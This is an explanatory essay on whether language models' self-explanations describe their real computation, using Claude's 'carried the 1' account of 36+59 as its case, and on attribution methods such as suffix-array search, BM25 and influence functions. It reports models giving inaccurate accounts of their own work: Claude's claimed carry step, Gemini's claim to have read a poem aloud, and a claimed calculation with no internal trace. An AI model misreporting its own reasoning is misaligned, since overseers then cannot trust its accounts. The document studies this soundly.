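# Tracing a language model's self-explanations to its training data

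## What a self-explanation is, and the case of Claude's addition

A self-explanation is a language model's own statement of how or why it produced an output. Chatbots write one whenever a user asks how they arrived at an answer. These explanations usually read well, but that is weak evidence that they are true. Language models learn from text, much of it by people explaining how to solve problems, so a model could produce a fluent account of its method just by repeating what people write in that situation. Training data attribution, a family of methods that link a model's output to the documents it learned from, might help distinguish such an account from one that describes what the model computed, though how far it can do so is an open question.

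### A sum and two accounts of it

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a short exchange with their model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They asked it for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to say briefly how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3+5+1=9), which is the method taught in school. The researchers had also traced the computation that produced the 95, and it does not look like the school method.

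The researchers use a technique called circuit tracing. They build a replacement model that approximates the original using about 30 million "features", each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 9. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of how the features affect each other and the output. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

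For 36+59, the graph splits into two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum. In it, features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other pathway handles only last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Lindsey and colleagues compare this step to a lookup table and note that the model, like many people, has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. Neither pathway determines the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

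The researchers first drew this graph for a bare prompt with no conversation around it. They then repeated the tracing on the chat itself, working back from the 95, and found the same set of features, which suggests that the model adds the same way in a chat. The model seems to compute the sum rather than recite a remembered line in which 36+59 equals 95. The feature for endings in 6 and 9 also becomes active in places with no plus sign, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is the volume number plus 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

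Claude's account of the sum is partly right. The step 6+9=15 matches what happens in the last-digit pathway. But the carried 1 and the exact sum of the tens match nothing in the pathways that the researchers describe, and Claude doesn't mention the rough estimate, which is half of the computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, class the case as an omission and call accounts of this type "lossy, not false". That seems too kind, because Claude's "carried the 1" asserts a step that the tracing did not find.

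The tracing evidence also has limits. Lindsey and colleagues get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, publish the successes, and stress that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of what happens in the model. So the tracing is good evidence that the two pathways exist, but weaker evidence that nothing resembling a carry happens anywhere in the model.

### Learning to add and learning to explain

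Anthropic's researchers attribute the mismatch to the way models learn. A language model works by next-token prediction. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could follow the text so far, and it writes by picking one, appending it and repeating. In pretraining, developers train the model on a vast general corpus, adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. In post-training, they train it on chosen dialogues, people's preferences between answers, and rewards, which turns a predictor of general text into an assistant.

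After "36+59=", the training corpus usually continues with the right sum, so training favours any internal machinery that gets sums right. The text does not show that machinery, and it need not resemble the method taught in school. After a question like "how did you get that?", the corpus continues with people saying they carried the 1, so training favours machinery that writes that. The prediction task does not require the machinery that writes explanations to draw on the machinery that adds. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learns to explain by "learning to simulate explanations in its training data", and it learns to add by a separate process, through whatever circuits training happens to produce.

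The circuits support half of this by showing that the account and the computation differ. The other half, that the account comes from explanations in the training text, is a reasonable inference given how many textbooks teach carrying. But the paper's section on addition does not trace the account to any document, and it reports no graph for the words "carried the 1". Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), says more cautiously that the mismatch "may reflect" this origin. The wording could also owe more to post-training dialogues than to any textbook. Or the model might work the sum a second time, column by column, while writing the explanation. The words would then describe a real computation, but a later one than the user asked about.

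Training data attribution looks for the sources of a self-explanation in the training data. A researcher chooses an output, or part of one, as the query, and the method scores how much each training document contributed to it. Some methods search for shared wording. Others, such as influence functions, estimate how the output's probability would change if a document had been given more or less weight in training. If the query were "carried the 1", such a method would return a ranked list of documents, and the researcher could check whether the top ones are mostly teaching material (textbooks, tutorials, worked solutions, forum answers).

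### Faithfulness, and explanations before and after the answer

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the process that produced the output. Barez and colleagues describe it more technically as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. This means it has to include the factors that mattered and correctly describe how they combined, but it need not mention every internal operation. By that standard, Claude could have given a faithful answer in one sentence by saying that it had estimated a bit over ninety and that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5.

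Plausibility is a separate property. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines it as how convincing an explanation appears, or how well it agrees with human reasoning. The carrying story is about as plausible as an explanation can be. Unfortunately, plausibility is the only one of the two properties that a user can judge by reading the explanation.

Much of the research on faithfulness concerns the chain of thought, in which a model writes out reasoning steps before it answers. Barez and colleagues discuss the 36+59 case under that heading, but Claude had already written 95 when the researchers asked for a reason, so its explanation can't have helped produce the answer. Reasoning written before an answer can help produce it, because each token a model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. Anthropic gives an example in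 which such reasoning appears faithful. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out its steps, and features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, were active inside the model. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, however, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the tools showed no trace of it.

Writing the reasoning before the answer does not guarantee that it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines cases in which the model has settled on its answer before the written reasoning begins. In that respect, the reasoning resembles an explanation given afterwards. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) reports that a chain of thought can misdescribe a model's reasoning and still influence its answer. An explanation given after the answer comes too late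 to influence it and can only describe the reasoning, accurately or not.

### Recycled text or a report of internals

There are two rival hypotheses about Claude's explanation. It may be a recycled explanation, meaning that learned explanatory text determines its content, which does not depend on the computation it is supposed to describe. In that case, Claude would still write that it carried the 1 even if it had added by some third method. Or it may be a report of internals, meaning that its content depends partly on the computation that produced the 95, so a different computation would have led to different words.

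The error in the 36+59 case suggests that Claude recycled an explanation from its training data, but whether an explanation is true does not settle whether it was recycled. If a model really did carry the one, reciting a textbook would give a faithful explanation by luck. A model with some real but poor access to its own workings could also give an unfaithful explanation without reciting anything.

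Sarkar's *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) made an early and uncompromising case against the idea that a self-explanation is a report. Sarkar argues that when a user asks a model to explain an output, the model generates the explanation through another run of next-token prediction. To explain the mechanism, it would have to draw on the training data, parameters or activations (the internal values a model computes as it processes text) that were involved in producing the output. If the model has no access to these when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them, "accurately or otherwise". The argument also applies when the user requests the answer and explanation in a single prompt, even though this may improve the answer. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside what they are supposed to explain. Herrewijnen and colleagues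 (2026) still give this argument as their first reason for calling self-explanations "questionably faithful".

The argument depends on the "if". Sarkar's point holds for the training corpus, since a model has no copy of it to consult. Activations are different, because in a transformer, the design behind Claude and most other current language models, attention layers carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Some of what the model computed on the way to 95 is therefore still available when it generates the words that follow. Whether the model uses that information when it explains itself is an empirical question, and the general point about next-token prediction does not settle it.

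In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) had three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters classify film-review snippets and food-recall notices, then asked them which words had mattered most. The models' choices tended to match those of human annotators, but did not reliably match estimates of each word's influence based on the models' attention and gradients. The researchers concluded that such an answer is the model's most probable explanation given its training data, and that any faithfulness it has comes from mimicking human assessment. A copied human explanation can be faithful if the same words influence both people and the model.

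A follow-up, *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025), included models of up to 70 billion parameters and a third task. It described the selected words as the model's "guess" based on training data. As with Claude's addition, the origin of the explanations is inferred from what they match and fail to match.

The qualification concerns a different request, in which Randl and colleagues asked the models to rewrite each text, with as few changes as possible, so that the label would flip. Anyone can check such a counterfactual by giving it back to the model and seeing whether the label changes. In the 2024 experiments, Llama 3-8B succeeded on 94 percent of the film reviews but only 29 percent of the food notices. The 2025 paper's remedy is to sample many candidates and discard those that fail the check.

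Model size also helps. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* and found that the share of rewrites that flip the label rises by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. They rightly warn against treating this as direct access to internal reasoning. A person who has never looked inside a model can also turn a bad review into a good one, so success at the task doesn't demonstrate such access.

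Comparing a model's self-explanations with explanations written by other models gives stronger evidence. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's behaviour on related inputs. Self-explanations brought gains of 11 to 37 percent on their scale, and they helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones. This is hard to explain if self-explanations only recycle training text, since a stronger model has presumably learned from much the same textbooks. The result isn't conclusive, because a model's answers and explanations could agree simply because both come from the same training, even if the explanations don't report how the model reached its answers. Mayne and colleagues also found that 5 to 15 percent of self-explanations were highly misleading.

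A model could also take its phrases from textbooks but choose among them according to what it has computed. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B on a fixed set of statements about how its answers would change without some cue in the prompt, such as a hint. The statements described the model before this training, and the training shifted its behaviour somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different statements, the model's statements fitted the new behaviour in 79 percent of cases on multiple-choice questions with hints, 82 percent on judgements of moral dilemmas and 63 percent on refusals.

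Training on a fixed body of text therefore taught the model to make statements that tracked its own changing behaviour. The effect disappeared when Guo and colleagues stopped keeping the model's behaviour close to its starting point during training. The statements were predictions of what the model would do with an edited prompt. Describing a method, as Claude did when it said it carried the 1, requires more, and a model might well be able to make such predictions without being able to describe its method.

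## What a trace would have to show

Suppose attribution traced Claude's words "carried the 1" mainly to arithmetic textbooks. It would be tempting to conclude that Claude had recycled its explanation. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. These textbooks shaped the explanation.
2. Their authors were describing how people add, and knew nothing about how Claude adds.
3. So the content of the explanation comes from how people add, and Claude's own computation had no part in it.
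4. So the explanation is not a report of that computation.

Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two. The textbooks could have supplied the words while the computation determined which words the model used. Every sentence a language model writes has sources in its training data, including any true sentences about itself. If Claude did add by carrying the 1 and could reliably report it, it would presumably still use textbook words, because those are the English words for that method. A child who has carried the 1 also describes it in words learned from a teacher.

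The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) make a more careful argument of this type about consciousness in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They compare language models to animals that mimic other species. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs, which are toxic, because predators avoid monarchs. Someone who knows this can't infer from a viceroy's wings that it is toxic. Similarly, language models produce text that resembles human text, for readers who normally treat such text as a sign of a mind, so we can't infer a mind from the text alone.

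But Schwitzgebel and Pober do not take step 4. They point out that a mimic may have the trait anyway, for example if the easiest way to grow a monarch's wing pattern were to produce a toxic chemical. Their argument removes a reason to believe that the mimic has the trait, but does not show that the mimic lacks it. Similarly, tracing "carried the 1" to a textbook would weaken the case for taking Claude's explanation of its sum at face value, but would not show that the computation had no influence on Claude's words.

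### How much a textbook source is worth

Finding a textbook source for an explanation might barely change the probability that it is recycled. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 200 explanations are recycled and 100 are true reports, and that attribution finds textbook sources for 95 percent of the recycled ones and 90 percent of the true reports. It then finds textbook sources for 95 + 90 = 185 explanations, of which 95, or about 51 percent, are recycled. The probability before the trace was 50 percent.

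Finding textbooks behind an explanation multiplies the odds that it is recycled by the ratio of the two rates, here 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If attribution found textbooks behind only 10 percent of true reports, the same finding would raise the probability that the explanation is recycled to about 90 percent. There is no reason to expect such a gap for arithmetic, since true and recycled accounts of carrying use the same vocabulary.

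More accurate attribution would not fix this. A perfect method would find the textbooks behind all 200 explanations, and the finding would then carry no information about which were which. (With the invented rates, a failure to find textbooks would actually be more informative. It would happen for 5 recycled explanations and 10 reports, which lowers the probability of recycling to a third. But a poor attribution method also comes back empty-handed.)

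### Changing the text and changing the computation

To separate the hypotheses, a researcher needs to know what the explanation depends on. According to Schwitzgebel and Pober, a pretrained model's responses would have been different if only the human texts it was trained on had been different, but not if only the world had been different. That is plausible for a statement such as "The capital of California is Sacramento", because the model has no contact with California. It is less obvious for a statement about the model's own computation, because the same system does the computation and writes the statement.

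Testing a self-explanation means varying the training text and the computation separately while keeping the question fixed. The content of a recycled explanation changes with the training text but not with the computation, while the content of a report changes with the computation but not with the training text. The wording of a report can still change with the training text. If every textbook called carrying "regrouping", even a perfect report would use that term, but it would still describe the same method.

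| When the explanatory texts change | When the computation changes | Verdict | What this would look like for 36+59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content changes | The content stays the same | Recycled explanation | After training on books that teach a different method, the model claims to have used that method, though it adds as before |
| The content stays the same | The content changes | Report | The model describes whichever method it used, and different textbooks alter only its wording |
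| The content changes | The content changes | Mixed case | The texts supply the methods that the model can describe, and the computation affects which one it picks |
| The content stays the same | The content stays the same | Neither, or a failed test | The model claims to have carried the 1 regardless, perhaps because of other training documents or the wording of the question |

Training data attribution is relevant only to the first column. Even a perfect estimate of how much a textbook influenced the words "carried the 1" would not show whether Claude would have written the same thing if it had added the numbers another way. A trace can therefore support only half of the claim that an explanation is recycled. To establish the other half, researchers have to change the computation and check whether the explanation stays the same.

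Even the first half is hard to test, because the model also learned to add from its training text. If developers removed all worked solutions and retrained the model, its explanation might change because it had lost the source of its wording, or because it now added differently. A cleaner experiment would remove passages that explain carrying, keep the bare sums, and check that the new model still adds through the same two pathways.

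Mixed cases may well be the most common. In Claude's answer, "6+9=15" could depend on the pathway that handles last digits while "carried the 1" comes from textbooks, so it makes more sense to test each claim than to judge the whole explanation at once. Alternatively, the computation may affect what the model writes, but the training text may contain no ready description of a rough estimate running alongside a last-digit lookup. The model might then produce the nearest description it has learned, which is carrying. That explanation would be wrong but would still depend on the computation. The published tracing of the sum does not rule this out.

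### When a machine's statement is evidence

The second column of the table has a counterpart in the philosophy of testimony. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asks when a machine's statement about itself is evidence that the statement is true. The paper is mostly about machines' claims about whether they are conscious, but its two conditions can also apply to explanations.

The reference condition requires the "I" in a statement to refer to the system that produces it. Šekrst takes this from work on self-locating thought by the philosophers John Perry and David Lewis. Knowing a fact about oneself is different from knowing it about a person who happens to be oneself. In Perry's example, a shopper could know that someone with a torn sack of sugar is making a mess without realising "I am making a mess". An "I carried the 1" repeated from training data raises a related worry, because the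 "I" in the original worked solution referred to a pupil or a teacher.

The causation condition requires the reported state to help produce the report. Šekrst draws on Jennifer Lackey's work on testimony and Fred Dretske's account of information, on which a signal carries information about a source only if it depends on that source in a lawful way. A person who says that it's raining gives others a reason to believe it, because the rain is part of why that person spoke. A tape recording of the same sentence gives no information about today's weather, even if it happens to be raining. The natural test is whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt the same.

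Causation matters more than the other condition for Claude's sum. Šekrst doesn't dispute the view that an assistant's "I" refers to the deployed system. On that view, "I carried the 1" is about Claude even if it is false. The causation condition doesn't require the report to be accurate or the speaker to be generally reliable.

Šekrst also traces models' statements about consciousness to particular training data, but does not draw the conclusion in step 4. Šekrst argues that even a complete account of where a sentence got its form leaves open whether some internal state also contributed to it. People also learn to talk about their feelings from other people, but their reports count as evidence because independent evidence shows that the reports depend on the speaker's state. For example, they vary with the intensity of a stimulus. Šekrst concludes that the causation condition "has not been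 met" for the models in the study, which is weaker than saying that it is false, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who cites the models' reports.

Šekrst derives a standard of admissibility from the two conditions, and parts of it would be useful for testing explanations. One part is that a misleading question should not change the report. If a user asked Claude why it had counted up from 59 to reach 95, a model with access to its computation should reject the premise. Agreement would suggest that the explanation depends on the question rather than on the computation. Another part is that researchers must identify the internal state by something other than its tendency to produce the report. Otherwise they may find only that a statement depends on the model's disposition to make it. The two pathways for 36+59 meet this requirement, because Lindsey and colleagues found them by working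 back from the answer, without using the explanation.

The source of the words also has a limited role in this standard. Šekrst cares whether a phrase was merely available in the training text or became the model's default through a stage of training on texts selected for that purpose. If developers had chosen post-training dialogues in which the assistant says that it carried the 1, the sentence would mainly be evidence of their choice, and it could be admissible only if it were shown to depend on the computation. If Claude had learned the phrase from textbooks in pretraining, that objection would not apply, but there would still be no positive reason to believe the explanation. So a trace that distinguishes pretraining from post-training sources would be more useful than one that just finds a textbook.

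### Reports that reach the state through the output

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use a looser standard. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. Unlike Šekrst's causation condition, this standard requires accuracy, but it does not require special inner access. They apply it to two examples from Google's Gemini models.

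In the first, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process in six steps, from brainstorming to revision. It claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not do. Comșa and Shanahan allow that other parts of the account could loosely match something real. For example, the early choice of a rhyme scheme did influence the later lines. But they consider mimicry of human self-reports by far the most plausible explanation, so they don't count the account as introspection.

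They reached that verdict without tracing any documents. A trace would be more informative here than it is for carrying, at least for the line about reading aloud. Human writers' accounts of revising a poem could easily contain that line, but a true report from Gemini would not, so the two rates in the probability calculation would differ widely.

The second example is about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Users of the programming interface can set it for each request, so the training data can't contain its current value. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote an odd sentence about stampeding hordes and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected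 the style of the sentence, and Gemini inferred the temperature from the style. Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal case of introspection.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this standard is too weak. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person then correctly says they have a fever, the fever caused the report, but nobody would call that introspection. Song and colleagues require privileged access, meaning that the model must access its state by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

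They also tested four GPT and Gemini models on the temperature task. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and when it asked for a factual one, they reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models given the same prompt and sentence. The requirement of privileged access has since influenced other work. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), for example, bases a strict definition of privileged access on the research by Song and colleagues.

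For anyone auditing explanations, Song and colleagues have the stronger argument, because there's no need to trust the model's account if an outsider could get the same information from the transcript. Their objection also means that an experimenter who changes the computation must keep the visible answer the same. Otherwise, the model could be reading its own output, as Gemini did with its sentence about elephants. A sum avoids this problem because 95 looks the same however the model reached it. If the explanation changed with the method while the question and the answer stayed the same, the information could not have come from the transcript.

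### People also explain themselves from shared theories

Psychologists raised this problem about people long before anyone raised it about language models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often explain their own choices by applying theories about why people do such things, many learned from their culture, rather than by remembering how they chose.

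In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, 52 passersby in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when giving a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that a pair's place on a table, unlike features such as its knit or sheerness, does not seem like a plausible reason for liking it.

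Another experiment they describe, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, is closer to the problem of recycled explanations. Participants read a job applicant's file and rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and asked participants how each detail had influenced their ratings. A second group guessed how such details would influence someone, without seeing the file. The two groups gave very similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99.

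For intelligence, the participants' explanations correlated at 0.94 with the real effects of the details, and the outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the participants' explanations correlated poorly with the real effects (−0.31 for likeability, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility), and the outsiders did no better. The same kind of shared theory seems to have produced both the accurate and the inaccurate explanations. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a highly accurate explanation is no evidence of introspective awareness if observers can match it. Song and colleagues proposed a similar standard for language models 48 years later.

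The experiments had weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. Critics objected to the statistical tests in the job-applicant study, and a reanalysis found evidence that participants did have some access to their own reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reply in philosophy, argues that introspection is about the process of deciding, while sceptics have tested people on causes of that process, such as the position of the stockings. On this view, a shopper could correctly describe comparing the fabrics and have no idea why the comparison favoured the pair on the right. This defence helps Claude less, because "carried the 1" is a claim about a step in the process.

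The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). They had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. They then compared the importance each person claimed to have given each attribute with the weights that best fitted that person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. Decision scientists who read a description of the homes task had predicted 0.44.

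Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, showed each one all of one person's choices, and paid them for accuracy in describing how that person had chosen. The people who had made the choices still did better, with correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. Shared theories can't easily explain that advantage, since the observers presumably had the same theories and had seen the same choices. The choices were artificial, though, and Morris and colleagues accept that people may have drawn on private knowledge, such as memories of earlier decisions, instead of introspection.

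To rule that out, they propose altering how people choose in a way they would be unlikely to predict, for instance with subtle visual cues, and checking whether the participants' explanations change to match. This is the test in the second column of the table, applied to people. It should be easier to run on a language model, because researchers can directly change a chosen step of the computation without changing the question.

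## How an explanation is traced: text search and influence estimates

Searching the training corpus for the words "carried the 1" is fast enough to cover trillions of tokens, but it doesn't use the model. Estimates of each document's influence on those words come closer to what a test of an explanation needs, though they rely on approximations and take far more computation.

### Searching for the same words

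Exact search at this scale uses a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text from any position to the end, and a suffix array lists all the starting positions, sorted alphabetically by suffix. For the text "banana", the order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Suffixes that begin with the same letters are next to each other, so a program can find every "an" by locating the first and last entries that begin with it (ana and anana). Doubling the corpus adds only about one step to each lookup.

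*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses suffix arrays to index corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens. The index takes up 7 bytes per token, and building it for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine with 128 processor cores. The search engine can count a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. Given "carried the 1", it would return the number of occurrences and the position of each. Many would presumably be worked additions, but some would come from phrases like "carried the 1992 election", because the index stores numbers digit by digit.

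Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tracing tool on this index for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from pretraining, post-training and a stage in between. It processes each response in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence or line.
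2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance, which it judges by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. It retrieves up to 10 documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how similar their wording is to the whole exchange.

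The first three steps, which are the most demanding, take 4.46 seconds on average. For a 40-token explanation, OLMoTrace would keep only two stretches, and "carried the 1" might not be one of them because its words are so common. Someone interested in that claim would do better to query the index directly. For Claude, only Anthropic could do this, since outsiders don't have the training data.

A match shows that the model's training data contained the words, but it doesn't show that the model wrote them because of the matching document. In one of the tool's showcase examples, OLMo correctly solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found one line of the solution, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the post-training data. The model may have memorised that line, but a model that had learned the general method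 could easily write it too. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating retrieved documents as causes of the output.

The absence of a match is also weak evidence. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, had the model Pythia-6.9B continue Wikipedia passages on four specialist topics. They collected 4,701 six-token sequences in which the model had given every token a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41 percent of these high-confidence sequences appeared in its training corpus, ranging from 25 percent for nuclear physics to 67 percent for drugs. The search may have missed some matches because the index and the model split text into tokens differently.

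Small changes in wording also defeat exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it did much worse than another search method, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share. A textbook that says "carried the one" would cause the same problem.

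### Searching for similar words

BM25, a standard score in search engines, tolerates such changes because it ignores word order and just looks for shared words. A document's score is the sum, over the words in the query, of

IDF × tf / (tf + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here tf is the number of times the word appears in the document, and k and b are constants that the researcher sets. The fraction rises towards 1 as tf grows, so the tenth mention of a word adds less than the first. Because of the term with the lengths, a longer document needs more mentions to get the same score.

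IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. It equals log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. If 950,000 of a million documents contain "the" and 10,000 contain "carried", then "the" has a weight of 0.05 and "carried" a weight of 4.6, about 90 times as much.

For the query "carried the 1", BM25 would mostly return documents that use the word "carried" a lot, some of which might be about shipping. The whole explanation would be a better query, since words such as "ones" and "tens" would raise the scores of arithmetic lessons. But a lesson that calls the same method "regrouping" would still score lower for not using the word "carried".

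BM25 scores do not depend on which model wrote the explanation. If a model trained on a million arithmetic lessons and a model trained on none wrote the same explanation, a search of the same corpus would produce the same ranking for both.

### Similar documents and influential documents

In June 2026, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues measured how much the documents most similar to a model's response overlap with those that most influenced it (*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*). They had six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters complete 100 prompts, such as "To open the locked door, you'll need". For each completed prompt, they ranked 100,000 web documents by BM25 and by estimated influence.

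For OLMo2-1B, the two rankings shared 11 percent of their top 100 documents. That is low, but two unrelated rankings would share only 0.1 percent. Agreement ranged from almost complete for some prompts to none for others. For the prompt about the locked door, the third most similar document was about Scrum, a way of managing software projects. It was irrelevant to the prompt and ranked 9,772nd for influence.

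The relationship was also asymmetric, because documents that shared many words with a response usually had some influence on it, but many influential documents shared few words with it. Of the 100 most similar documents, 34 percent were among the 1,000 most influential, but only 28 percent of the 100 most influential were among the 1,000 most similar. The gap was wider when Anders and colleagues mixed each top 100 with 100 random documents and used the other measure to tell them apart. They reported the AUC, which is the probability that a top document outscores a random one, so 0.5 is chance. Influence scores separated similar documents from random ones with an AUC of 0.83, while BM25 separated influential documents from random ones with an AUC of only 0.63.

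To save compute, Anders and colleagues suggest a compromise, selecting candidates with BM25 and ranking only those by influence. This would be risky for tracing a self-explanation. Whether BM25 keeps the influential documents depends on the weaker of the two results, the 0.63. And if BM25 selects documents that contain "carried" and "tens", the most influential candidates will probably be arithmetic lessons whatever the model learned from, so the auditor would find textbooks partly because BM25 had selected them.

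The study sampled its documents at random from a public web corpus, and some of the models may never have trained on them. It also ranked documents without regard to the sign of their influence, so a document that made a response less likely could still come near the top.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar split with factual questions. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the answer, but training the model for one more step on a passage raised the answer's probability about 2.5 times as much when the passage was chosen by their influence method rather than by BM25.

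### From leaving out a document to the influence function

The most direct way to measure a document's influence, called the leave-one-out test, is to retrain the model without that document and see how the probability of the query changes. Testing every document this way would take a separate training run for each one, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result from a single trained model. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

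The derivation, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set out in full, replaces the removal of a document with a tiny change in its weight. Let θ stand for all the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on a document z, which is minus the log-probability that the model gives to its text. Training looks for the θ that makes the average loss over all n documents as low as possible. Now give one document z an extra weight ε, so that training minimises

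(average loss over all n documents) + ε × L(z, θ)

When ε is 0, this is the original training run. When ε is −1/n, the extra term cancels the document's share of the average, which amounts to leaving the document out. When ε is +1/n, the extra term adds a second copy of the document.

At the lowest point of a smooth function, the slope is zero in every direction. If ε changes slightly, the lowest point moves to wherever the slope is zero again. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

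H × (dθ/dε) + d = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹d

Here d is the document gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss on the document rises as that parameter increases. H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The derivative dθ/dε describes how the trained parameters would shift if the document had slightly more weight in training.

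What the researcher wants is the effect of that shift on the query. Let q be the query gradient, which is the same kind of list as d but for the loss on the query. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes at the rate −qᵀH⁻¹d, where qᵀ means multiplying q entry by entry with what follows and adding up the results. A lower loss means a higher probability, so it is convenient to drop the minus sign and define

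influence score = qᵀH⁻¹d

With this sign convention, a positive score means more weight on the document would make the query more probable. Removing the document would lower the query's log-probability by about the score divided by n. Koh and Liang used the opposite sign because they reported the change in the query's loss when the document gains weight. Others start from the gradient of the query's log-probability, which puts a minus sign in the formula but gives the same score as the one used here.

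A model with two parameters shows why the Hessian matters. Suppose the query gradient is (1, 2) and the Hessian has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian then divides its first entry by 4 and its second by 1.

| Document | Gradient | Score without the Hessian | Score with the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1×2 + 2×0 = 2 | 1×2/4 + 2×0/1 = 0.5 |
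| B | (0, 1) | 1×0 + 2×1 = 2 | 1×0/4 + 2×1/1 = 2 |

Without the Hessian, documents A and B would have equal influence. But the loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, so the rest of the training data constrains the first parameter more tightly. Extra weight on A therefore moves that parameter less than the gradient alone suggests, and A has only a quarter of B's influence. With 1,000 training documents, removing B would lower the query's probability by about 0.2 percent of its value, and removing A would lower it by about 0.05 percent. A document with gradient (0, −1) would score −2, and removing it would make the query slightly more probable.

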